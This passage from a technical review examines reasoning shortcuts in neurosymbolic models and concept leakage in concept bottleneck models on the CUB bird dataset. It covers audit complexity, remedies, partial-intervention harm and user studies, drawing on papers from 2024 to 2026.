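- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One shortcut is enough to show that a task is unsafe, and anyone can check it quickly. To show that a task is safe, the auditor has to exclude every alternative, and all known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.
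- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.
- Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Here the auditor has a list of possible labels, each of which fixes one or more features, and wants to remove all shortcuts with as few labels as possible.

Finding no shortcuts is reassuring only if the auditor's search was complete. The auditor may also have to estimate the number of shortcuts, or use more labels than necessary to repair them. But finding some repair is easy, since labelling every ambiguous feature always works.

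These results are about the task itself and hold before anyone trains a network on it. Checking whether a particular network confuses pedestrians with red lights is much simpler, because an auditor can compare its outputs with labels on a sample of pictures. But this check requires labels and covers only the combinations in the sample.

The worst case is also not typical. Takemura and colleagues' complete search took about a third of a second on each of four digit tasks. They also tried simplified versions of four harder tasks. For BDD-OIA, they used 21 features and eight hand-made scenes in place of the real data, and the program reached its limit of 10,000 alternative readings in about half a second. The real dataset might exclude some of those readings. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced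 rsbench, a collection of test tasks that includes a tool for estimating the number of shortcuts in larger tasks.

The repair method finds a shortcut, fixes one feature that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. The digit tasks needed one or two fixes, while BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its features fixed. On SDD-OIA, a synthetic driving task that also has 21 features, the method failed to finish in 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues consider this consistent with their NP-hardness result, but that result is about finding the smallest repair. As they describe the method, each round fixes a new feature, so 21 rounds should always be enough. The program they ran may differ from the description.

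Their analysis also groups shortcuts by symmetry, counting two readings as related if a renaming turns one into the other, and this can mislead an auditor. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that the definition applies the same renaming to every feature, which makes no sense when one feature is a colour and another is a shape. An auditor could make the definition apply by giving every feature the same number of values. On CLE4EVR, however, this makes 90.91 percent of the pairs of readings look unrelated, and which pairs these are depends on the order in which the features are listed. When Xu allowed each feature its own renaming, the figure fell to 0.

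### What trained networks learn

A task can have shortcuts that no network ever learns, so researchers also have to look at trained networks. The 2026 paper *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* includes a playing-card experiment with NeurASP, a system that trains a network through a logic program. The program values each card by multiplying its rank by a number for its suit, so the 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades are both worth 6. In five training runs, the final answers converged to the same accuracy, but accuracy at identifying the cards settled at very different levels. Each run confused a different set of cards. These shortcuts did not occur when every card had a unique value.

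Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained several systems on the four sums from the digit task and then added further sums. Each system had 10,000 training examples and ten runs. These are the percentages of digits from 0 to 4 that some of the systems read correctly:

| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
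|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, rule written as arithmetic | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, rule written as a list of digit pairs | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

NeurASP's average of 41 percent is about what any of the five shortcuts would score. Each shortcut gets the zeros and ones right and everything else wrong, and zeros and ones make up about 41 percent of the standard test images of these five digits. If even one of the ten runs had found the correct reading, the average would have been about 47 percent. NeurASP therefore seems to have learned a shortcut, or something equally wrong, in every run.

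In the second column, the data include 0 + 2 = 2, so only the correct reading fits, but NeurASP with the arithmetic rule still scored 41.1 percent. This is an ordinary training failure rather than a reasoning shortcut, because a network that misreads "2" will also get 0 + 2 wrong, and checking the answers would reveal it. The same is true of DeepProbLog's 0.2 percent, since any system that had learned 0 + 0 = 0 would read zeros correctly. Takemura and Inoue say such systems struggle to escape their initial shortcuts, but their table omits accuracy on the sums, which would help distinguish the two kinds of failure.

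The paper's own method also had some help. In the rules the paper prints for it, a pair with the sum 5 must be a 2 followed by a 3. Arithmetic alone doesn't imply this, and a rule that specific is close to labelling the digits.

In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from all sixes and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning to recognise sixes, by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. DeepProbLog avoided that classification for 93.7 percent of the sixes and recognised none of them as sixes. Its overall accuracy was still 87.2 percent because the other nine digits had labels. DeepStochLog, a related system, recognised 97.7 percent of the sixes, and the matrix method recognised 92.3 percent.

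Shortcuts are much rarer when the training data cover more combinations. Xu trained networks on the digit arithmetic tasks in rsbench, with ten runs per task, and checked 40,000 predictions. Only 94 combined a right answer with wrong digits, and in all 94 the answer was a product equal to zero. Any digit times 0 is 0, so misreading the 7 in 0 × 7 doesn't change the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 fixed the answer in the way 0 had, the errors occurred in problems with a 7 instead. Twelve other answers could also be reached from more than one set of digits, but the networks made no such errors on them. Xu calculated that ordinary misreadings would produce about 6.2 of these errors per run, compared with the 9.4 observed, so training on answers accounts for only about a third of them.

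The result was very different for CLE4EVR's matching rule, where twenty networks that Xu trained on simulated inputs made 20,223 errors that left the answer correct. The number of shortcuts a network learns therefore depends heavily on the rule, so a low rate on one task is no reason to trust the features learned on another.

### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to label some of the features. In the digit task with four sums, one labelled "2" is enough, because it fixes the value of a. Andolfi and Giunchiglia obtained large improvements with one labelled example per feature value, as the previous section described.

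Labels are less effective when a network processes a whole scene at once. The network may memorize the labelled combinations of features and still misread the others. In the worst case, someone has to label every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no feature. A large pretrained model could supply labels with little human effort, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models get even some basic visual features wrong.

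Training on several tasks that share features can also help. Suppose the network has to predict both the sum and the product of two digits, and let a be the value it assigns to the digit 2. The digits 2 and 3 have sum 5 and product 6, so a(5 − a) = 6 and a is 2 or 3. The digits 2 and 4 have sum 6 and product 8, so a(6 − a) = 8 and a is 2 or 4. Only a = 2 satisfies both equations.

This works because "2" appears in both sums. Marconato and colleagues recommend the same combination for a dataset with just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and mistakenly state that it leaves only the correct reading. The network can still swap "4" with "5", or "3" with "2", because the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum or product. A third task from their discussion, predicting whether the first digit is greater than the second, would rule out these swaps.

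Sometimes the designer can change the rules instead. For the car, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a light can't be red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, a network that reports the pedestrian as a red light then breaks this rule, because it reports both colors. This works only if the training data includes such scenes, and it can't help with addition, because the rules of addition are fixed. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) tests a softer version, which gives the network background knowledge about how features relate. It improved the results only where this knowledge resolved an ambiguity that the answers left open.

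Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network redraws the image from the features the first one reports, and training penalises poor copies. This discourages giving two different digits the same reading, because the second network then can't determine which digit to draw. All five shortcuts in the table of digit readings give different digits the same reading, so reconstruction should remove them. But it can't remove a shortcut that consistently swaps two features. If the first network always reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, the second can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever it receives "red light". Dashcam pictures are also hard to redraw from a handful of features, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that reconstruction fails on the more challenging tasks in rsbench.

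Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies and record where each has prevented all shortcuts. Several have done so on digit sums. Researchers have tried four on BDD-OIA, the driving task, where a wrong feature could do the most harm. None of the four, which include feature labels and labelled examples, prevented all shortcuts there.

If shortcuts remain, it is still possible to identify which features are doubtful. A 2024 method called BEARS trains a group of networks, usually five to ten, to find different readings that all give correct answers. One network may report pedestrians as red lights while another reports red lights as pedestrians. The system then averages their reports, so "red light" and "pedestrian" come out as uncertain and "green light" as certain. The method needs no feature labels, and if labels become affordable later, the uncertainty shows which features to label first.

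Ordinary two-stage models rarely show this doubt because, as Marconato and colleagues explain, most of them give each feature a separate probability. Suppose the evidence shows that the car must stop, but not whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian. If the network gives each a probability of 0.5, the chance that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the program gives a 25 percent probability that the car may go. Training penalises that answer, so the network learns to give one of the two features a high probability, whether or not it is the right one. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by using a single network that fills in the features step by step, each depending on those before it. In experiments, it did as well as or better than bears at matching its confidence to its accuracy and at identifying features in unfamiliar data.

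Engineers can also correct the names after training. If labelled pictures show that a network has swapped "red light" and "pedestrian", an engineer can exchange the two names. This fails when the network has merged two features. For example, if it reads both "2" and "4" as 3, renaming cannot separate them.

### Reading an explanation that rests on a shortcut

Suppose the car with the swapped features stops for a pedestrian when there is no red light, and displays "red light: yes, pedestrian: no, therefore stop". The program did exactly this, so the explanation is faithful to the decision stage. But a reader who takes the feature names literally will wrongly believe that the car stopped for a red light.

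Correcting only one of the two wrong features can turn a right answer into a dangerous one. If the reader notices that there is no red light and sets that feature to "no", both features are now "no" and the program answers "go", even though a person is on the road. She has to correct both features to get the right answer for the right reason.

Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer can prove that the program always outputs "stop" when "pedestrian" is "yes", but the proof guarantees nothing about people on the road if the network labels them as something else.

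Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts do no harm if a user only wants correct answers on the kind of data the model was trained on. They matter to anyone who wants to read the model's reasons or reuse its features. In the traffic task, a reader checking a single decision can't detect the swap from the list of features alone, but can easily see that the light is green if the picture is shown next to the explanation.

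## Bird identification from named attributes

The leaf and traffic networks learned their features from final answers alone, which allowed reasoning shortcuts. Concept bottleneck models usually learn from labelled features as well, and researchers test most of them on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one online worker recorded which of 312 attributes were present, such as a red wing or a curved beak, and rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite).

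Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found CUB in 72 of them and the next most popular dataset in 22. They also list CUB's weaknesses: noisy, missing and subjective annotations, and no clear practical reason for anyone to correct a bird's attributes.

Most papers use a version of the dataset that Koh and colleagues prepared. They kept 112 attributes and took a majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species have identical labels. If most photographs of a species show a red breast, a photograph taken from behind also gets the label "red breast". The voted labels are called class-level, and the workers' original answers are called per-image.

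### Three ways to train the model

In a concept bottleneck model for CUB, the perception stage M turns a photograph into 112 scores between 0 and 1. The decision stage P is usually a linear layer. For each species, it multiplies every score by a weight and adds the results, then picks the species with the highest total. With 200 species, P has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, so a person can read it, but it is much longer than the fifteen rules for leaves.

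There are three ways to train the two stages:

- Independent: M learns to predict the attribute labels from photographs, and P separately learns to predict the species from the true labels.
- Sequential: M learns first, and P then learns from the scores that M produces.
- Joint: both learn at once, by minimising (species error) + λ × (attribute error). The number λ sets how much the attributes matter.

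In concept embedding models, a popular variant, the network produces two lists of numbers for each attribute, one for "present" and one for "absent", each typically 16 numbers long. It mixes the two lists in proportion to the attribute's score and passes the mixture to P. The user sees 112 scores, while P receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers. When a user corrects an attribute, the model switches from one list to the other, but both lists depend on the photograph.

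### How a score carries more than its name

Suppose two species of gull both have grey wings, and no other attribute on the list tells them apart. The network gives "grey wings" a score of 0.97 for Western gulls and 0.90 for California gulls. A screen would show "present" for both. But P can compute

100 × (score − 0.935)

and answer "Western" when the result is positive. The results are 3.5 and −3.5, which the usual conversion turns into a 97 percent and a 3 percent probability of a Western gull. The score now identifies the species as well as describing the wings. This is leakage.

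Joint training rewards this leakage. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Reporting 0.90 instead of 1 for grey wings adds −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, to the attribute penalty. Telling the gulls apart reduces the species penalty from 0.69, the penalty for an even guess, to about 0.03. Unless λ is large, leaking therefore lowers the total penalty. Sequential training doesn't push M to create such differences, but P can use any that happen to exist. In independent training, P receives only zeros and ones, so it can't learn what 0.90 means.

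Leakage can also make an accurate correction produce a wrong answer. If a user looks at the California gull, agrees that its wings are grey and sets the score to 1, P computes 6.5 and switches from the right answer to "Western" with near certainty.

Researchers distinguish two forms of leakage. In task leakage, an attribute's score gives more information about the species than the true attribute does. In inter-concept leakage, the score gives more information about another attribute than the true attribute does. The two conditions are I(sᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y) and I(sᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ), where I(a; b) is the information that a gives about b, y is the species, cᵢ is the true attribute, sᵢ is its score, and cⱼ is another attribute. Researchers can't compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so they rely on indirect tests.

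*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* runs one such test by retraining a model after shuffling the attribute labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the picture or its class, so a model that relies only on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10 percent on a dataset with ten classes. Any higher accuracy is leakage. The test shows how much leakage a design permits, but a model trained on the correct labels may leak less.

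### What the bird labels can support

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first compared the class-level and per-image labels, which agree on only about 82 percent of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers rated as definite raises agreement to about 84 percent.

Some of the conflicts involve attributes that a photograph hides. But in 64 to 65 percent of them, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. One reason is that a majority vote erases differences between males and females. Workers also made mistakes. One labelled a bird's body and tail in a photograph that shows only its head.

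A network whose outputs exactly matched what the workers saw would therefore score about 82 percent against the class-level labels. The two models that the researchers trained on these labels scored about 95 percent. A model could do this by recognising the species and outputting its fixed list of attributes, which would make the explanation circular, as in the basil example. A network could also exceed 82 percent by being right where a worker was wrong, but 95 percent accuracy on attributes is still poor evidence that it detected them in the image.

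Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the attributes identify a species. They gave several kinds of classifier the true attribute labels for each photograph, but not the photograph itself. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5 percent of the birds correctly. Random guessing would get 0.5 percent right, and common concept bottleneck models exceed 70 percent.

They call the 37 percent a reference point, not a limit, because the labels are noisy and "red" or "not red" leaves out shade, which a network can legitimately use. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores its attributes, but it needs an explanation.

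The measured leakage depends on whether the attributes are labeled by species or by image. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats the same 112 attributes as complete because they predict the species perfectly. This is true of the class-level labels, which give each species its own profile. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as a model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. By that measure, no model can leak on the class-level labels, because the best possible accuracy is already 100 percent. If the best possible accuracy on the per-image labels is 37.5 percent, an ordinary concept bottleneck model with 58.2 percent accuracy leaks by about 21 points.

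### Predicting the species from the displayed scores

To find out whether the displayed scores account for a model's answers, Saralajew and colleagues used probes. They froze each trained model, recorded its 112 scores for every photograph, and trained a new linear classifier to predict the species from those scores. If the classifier does much worse than the model, the model is probably using something the user can't see. They repeated the test with each score rounded to "present" or "absent". These are the resulting percentages of birds identified, averaged over three runs:

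| Model | Labels | Model's own answer | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Model minus first probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | class-level | 76.91 | 69.68 | 69.54 | 7.23 |
| Concept bottleneck | class-level | 72.64 | 69.03 | 68.45 | 3.61 |
| Concept embedding | per-image | 67.52 | 52.21 | 38.76 | 15.31 |
| Concept bottleneck | per-image | 58.20 | 57.16 | 52.06 | 1.04 |

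The concept embedding model was more accurate than the probe on its scores, by 7.23 percentage points with class-level labels and 15.31 with per-image labels. A third probe, on the model's hidden lists of numbers, reached 74.98 and 68.56 percent respectively, close to the model's accuracy. The information missing from the scores was therefore in those lists, and the probing method was strong enough to find it.

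The ordinary concept bottleneck model also did slightly better than its probe, although its decision stage should receive only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the probe was trained afterwards, while the model's own decision stage was trained together with its perception stage. If so, a gap of 1 to 4 points may be little evidence of hidden information, and the 7.23-point gap is weaker evidence than the 15.31-point gap.

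Rounding each score to "present" or "absent" tests for the kind of leakage in the gull example. With per-image labels, rounding lowered the concept embedding model's accuracy by 13.45 points. With class-level labels it made almost no difference, because each species has a unique list of present and absent attributes and the network had learned to reproduce it. The rounded list was enough to identify most birds. Showing users only rounded scores, or passing only those to P, therefore doesn't remove leakage from a model trained on class-level labels.

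### Restricting the network to small patches

An attribute such as "red wing" concerns a small part of the picture, but a standard image network sees most or all of the picture when it computes a score. Saralajew and colleagues compared such a network, ResNet50, with BagNets, which compute each local feature from a small square patch. Their version takes the highest score that any patch gives to an attribute, so each displayed score comes from one known patch. They trained these models on class-level attribute labels only and used a probe to measure how well the scores identified the species:

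| What the network sees for each score | Attributes correct | Species correct, from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The largest patch covers about 2 percent of a 224 × 224 pixel image, so most of the species information in the first network's scores seems to come from outside any single patch.

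Some of that information is legitimate. Accuracy on the attributes also falls, and the researchers note that a small patch can't contain a whole shape or pattern. Changing the network may also have changed more than the size of its view. The researchers consider 43 percent close to what the true attributes support, but the 37 percent reference comes from per-image labels, and with those labels the network with 33-pixel patches reached only 25 percent.

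Training the 33-pixel network jointly on species and attributes raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent but lowered attribute accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent, which is the trade-off the gull example predicts. Sharing one internal representation among all the attributes, instead of giving each its own, lowered both accuracies in this setup.

The fourth choice was how to calculate a score. An ordinary model multiplies the length of the image's internal vector, the length of the attribute's vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the cosine measures how well the image matches the attribute. In a separate test on a standard model, the two lengths explained 99.7 percent of the variation in scores. When the researchers held both lengths constant, accuracy at identifying species fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent.

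### Looking for a tail and finding a head

Since each score in the patch network comes from a known patch, the researchers could check where the network had looked. CUB marks the position of 15 body parts. They counted a score as correctly placed if its patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right part:

| Body part | Class-level training | Per-image training |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
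| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, the network mostly used the head to predict the attributes of other parts. The head is often enough to identify the species, and the species determines the tail label. A user who traced the score for "tail: striped" could therefore find that it came from the bird's eye. Per-image labels reduced the problem, but the network still rarely found tails and legs, which are small.

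A second experiment was also suitable for concept embedding models, whose scores don't come from single patches. The researchers blurred the body part that an attribute describes and measured how far the attribute's score fell. For comparison, they also blurred random areas and unrelated parts.

In the concept embedding model, blurring the part an attribute described lowered that attribute's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for blurring an unrelated part and 0.017 for blurring a random area. The scores therefore hardly depended on the relevant parts. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases. A user comparing the scores before and after blurring would have seen almost no reason for the new prediction.

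In the patch network, blurring the correct part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for a random area. Most of this drop came from the head, where blurring lowered scores by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for other parts.

Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' numbers directly, since the models differ in scale, image preparation and test cases. The numbers also call for caution because a score near 1 can stay there even when the value the network computes it from changes a lot, and because the researchers don't report how often random blurs change the answer. Some of the 19.4 percent may therefore be due to blurring itself. But earlier experiments they cite support the same conclusion. In one, scores kept 87 to 90 percent of their value after the relevant region had been deleted.

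### Correcting attributes automatically

The audit did not test what happens when someone corrects an attribute. Other researchers simulate such corrections by replacing the predicted values with labels from the dataset and measuring accuracy again. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rises steadily with the number of attribute groups corrected. Models that pass on only "present" or "absent" start much lower and improve slowly at first, but eventually reach high accuracy.

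In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the score of every attribute labelled as present increased accuracy on CUB from 76.46 to 83.16 percent. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, so that they raised the wrong scores, accuracy fell to 53.54 percent. The model's answers therefore depend on which scores are raised, not just on the scores being higher.

In the same experiment, the correct labels fixed 60.67 percent of the errors but also made 9.92 percent of the right answers wrong. On CUB's 5,794 test photographs, that is about 828 errors fixed and 440 introduced.

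These tests can overstate what a person could achieve. If the corrections come from class-level labels, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on CUB, a full set of them identifies the species exactly, so the program is supplying the answer in another form. A person looking at a single photograph can't see attributes that are out of view, and may disagree with the majority vote about the rest. The later experiment in which people worked with sparrow attributes is a better guide to human use.

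### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument for leakage starts from incomplete attribute lists. For example, a model that relies on a list without "scales" can't reliably identify reptiles, however much it is trained.

For leakage to be harmless, the extra information must not interfere with corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Divide what P receives into a named part, which corrections change, and a remainder r. First, the remainder should contain everything the image reveals about the answer that the true attributes c leave out:

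I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The second condition is localisation. Each attribute's contribution to the answer should be entirely in its own named part, so that correcting that part changes the whole contribution and nothing else.

The proposed training method adds an intervention loss. During training, the program replaces all the named values with the true ones, leaves the remainder alone, and penalises any error in the species that P then predicts. With the best possible P, this loss equals the uncertainty about the species that remains after seeing c and r:

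H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can reduce the loss only by increasing the second term, as the first condition requires. This proof assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that localisation tends to follow anyway, because using the values that corrections change is simpler for a network than storing the same information elsewhere.

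An experiment supports this argument. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and sometimes overwrote them with true attribute values during training, but never penalised the network for getting an attribute wrong. The neurons still learned to predict the attributes fairly well. On average, a neuron ranked a bird with its attribute above a bird without it 80.79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

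The main comparison uses a reduced version of CUB with 22 of the 112 attributes. The strict model has independent training and no extra information. The leaky model also has 500 unnamed values and was trained with the intervention loss. The strict model identified 47.61 percent of the birds and the leaky model 73.31 percent, though their attribute scores were nearly equal, at 93.90 and 93.65 percent on the same ranking measure. The leaky model also benefited more from corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 attributes corrected.

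Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the two models use the attributes in the same way. For each species, the test takes the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. The strict model and the leaky model trained with the intervention loss shared an average of 4.31. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and the difference between the two averages is not statistically significant. Without the intervention loss, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the strict one. Picking five of the leaky model's 522 inputs at random would have given an average of about 0.05.

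This is good evidence that the leaky model's largest weights are on sensible attributes, but it doesn't show that those attributes decide the answer. If five attributes each add 2 to a species' total and 500 unnamed values each add 0.1, the attributes contribute 10 and the unnamed values 50, even though the five largest weights all belong to attributes. The leaky model's 26-point advantage over the strict one suggests that its unnamed values matter for many birds.

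### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that the usual training requires each internal value to predict its attribute but doesn't prevent the value from containing other information. In principle, a single value could encode the whole photograph and still meet the requirement. Correcting that value would then overwrite the other information too.

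They measured how much a model's internal values reveal about features outside the named list, beyond what the listed features already imply. On MPI3D, a set of computer-controlled images in which the task is to name an object's shape, an ordinary network's internal values reduced the uncertainty about such a feature by 35.0 percent, and a concept bottleneck model's reduced it by 28.1 percent. Naming the concepts therefore removed only a small part of the unlisted information. Some models even retained information about features irrelevant to the answer.

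Their remedy penalizes any internal value that differs from a fixed number for its concept, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". At full strength, the penalty reduced the 28.1 percent to zero, but accuracy on shapes fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent. Almost all of the concept bottleneck model's success on this task had come from information outside its named concepts.

The effect is much smaller on CUB. The ordinary network and the concept bottleneck model both removed 3.8 percent of the uncertainty about unlisted attributes, and the strictest new model removed 2.4 percent, with variation of about one point between runs. Accuracy on species fell from 77.6 to 73.5 percent. A mild penalty did not reduce accuracy, but it removed little leakage. The objection is sound in principle, but its effect on CUB is small by this measure.

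Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several attributes can increase a concept bottleneck model's errors. Espinosa Zarlenga would reply that such models lacked suitable training, which the intervention loss is meant to provide.

### Corrections that help only when complete

The intervention loss tests only the case in which all the attributes are correct, but a user will usually correct only a few. With 50 attributes, the loss covers one of 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) possible sets of corrections.

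Correcting only one of two errors can make a right answer wrong if the errors had cancelled out. Suppose P adds the scores for "grey wings" and "hooked bill", and answers "species B" if the total exceeds 1.5 and "species A" otherwise. The bird belongs to species A and has grey wings and a straight bill. The network misreads both attributes, giving 0 for grey wings and 1 for a hooked bill, so the total is 1 and the answer is right. If the user corrects only the wings, the total becomes 2 and the answer is wrong. Correcting the bill as well brings the total back to 1 and makes the answer right again.

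In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee safe corrections. Replacing predicted attributes with true ones can increase the error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and the first condition holds as closely as desired. The remainder r may have adapted to the network's mistakes, and it doesn't change when a user corrects them. The theorem establishes that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

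Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 CUB attributes and corrected each set's attributes in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 attributes reduced the average penalty for species errors. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the average penalty at some point rose above its level before any correction. They then added a monotonic loss, which penalises the model in training whenever one more correction makes the prediction worse. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

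The typical harm on CUB was small, despite the 91.2 percent figure. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) counts an order as harmful if the average penalty rises by more than 0.00000001 at any stage. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 with the intervention loss, equivalent to a drop of about half a percent in the probability given to the right species, and 0.0004 with the monotonic loss. These are averages over many birds, so the rise for an individual bird can be much larger.

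Lai and colleagues also question whether the monotonic loss makes corrections better. They split the effect of corrections into harm, the average increase in the penalty, and useful gain, the average decrease:

penalty after = penalty before + harm − gain

Corrections can do less harm to a model because it responds less to all of them, which also reduces the gain, or because its original prediction was worse. Suppose a correction raises one model's penalty from 0.80 to 0.82 and leaves another's at 0.85. Only the first model is harmed, but its penalty is lower than the second's both before and after the correction.

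When they repeated the CUB experiment, the monotonic loss reduced harm but worsened the overall penalty in all 80 attribute sets. Nearly all of the worsening was present before any correction. In a second experiment, they gave the models identical starting predictions and corrected one attribute at a time. Just scaling the size of the responses then matched the monotonic loss to within 0.0005 in average harm, gain and final penalty.

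They found a related problem in breast ultrasound, where a radiologist might correct a tumour's recorded margin before reading the estimated risk of cancer. Training for the worst possible set of corrections, instead of the average one, reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced useful gain by even more, so a hospital that chose its model by harm alone would have picked the less helpful one.

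Marcou and colleagues try to repair the cause, which is that the remainder doesn't change when a user corrects an attribute. Their model learns how named and unnamed values vary together. In the simplest case, with one of each, correcting the named value by d shifts the unnamed one by

(covariance of the two values / variance of the named value) × d

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, a correction of 2 moves the unnamed value by 1. Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing models when the attribute list is incomplete, and that corrections still work. A user's corrections now change the unnamed values too, but the model still doesn't label what those values represent.

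### Whether a partial explanation counts as inspection

Much of this dispute is about what an explanation is for. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts often explain their own judgments only partially. The leaky model's explanation includes some of the real reasons for its decision, people can correct it, and it identifies far more birds correctly. The strict model's explanation is supposedly no more complete.

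That comparison confuses explaining why a bird is a Western gull with explaining why a model said it was. An incomplete list of attributes can't fully do the first, but it can fully explain a strict model's answer, because the model had nothing else to go on. If the answer is wrong, a reader can recalculate it from the list and see that the list was too short. The leaky model can give different answers for two photographs with identical attribute scores, and the list can't explain the difference.

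The leaky model is better for a birdwatcher who wants the right name and an occasional chance to correct it. An auditor who has to establish that the model doesn't use the background needs the strict one, because a partial list of reasons can't rule out an unlisted one. Even a strict model is enough for the auditor only if its scores are grounded. If the score for "webbed feet" really responds to water in the background, the background can still affect the decision through that score.

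Kalampalikis and colleagues offer a way to make a partial explanation more informative. Their model restricts which attributes can influence which answers and discourages reliance on a separate channel for unnamed information. They also propose a measure of how much the predictions depend on that channel. A user would still not know what the unnamed information was, but could see how much of the decision the named attributes do not explain.

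## People working with the features: emails, sparrows, skin lesions and blackjack

The bird experiments took their corrections from a dataset rather than from people. Studies with people measure whether users like an explanation, whether they can predict the model's answer from it, and whether they make better decisions. An explanation can succeed on some of these measures and fail on others. For example, a birdwatcher might enjoy seeing a list of features and work out from it that the model will answer "Savannah sparrow", yet not notice that the bird is a different species.

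### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how people make decisions. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. A concept bottleneck model reported six features for each item, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and a linear layer computed the answer from them.

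One group had no help, one saw only the model's answer, one also saw the six features, and one could edit the features and watch the answer change. Everyone judged ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight and wrong on two, so a participant who always accepted its answer would score 80 percent. These are the participants' scores:

| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
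| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable features | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three groups that had help did significantly better than the group without it, but did not differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, both groups that saw features did significantly better than the unaided group (p = 0.016 for visible features and p = 0.005 for editable ones), but the group that saw only the answer did not (p = 0.512). A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

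Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups given features and the group given the answer alone (p = 1 for visible features and 0.637 for editable ones, after correction for multiple comparisons). The groups with features also scored only two or three points more than they would have by copying the model.

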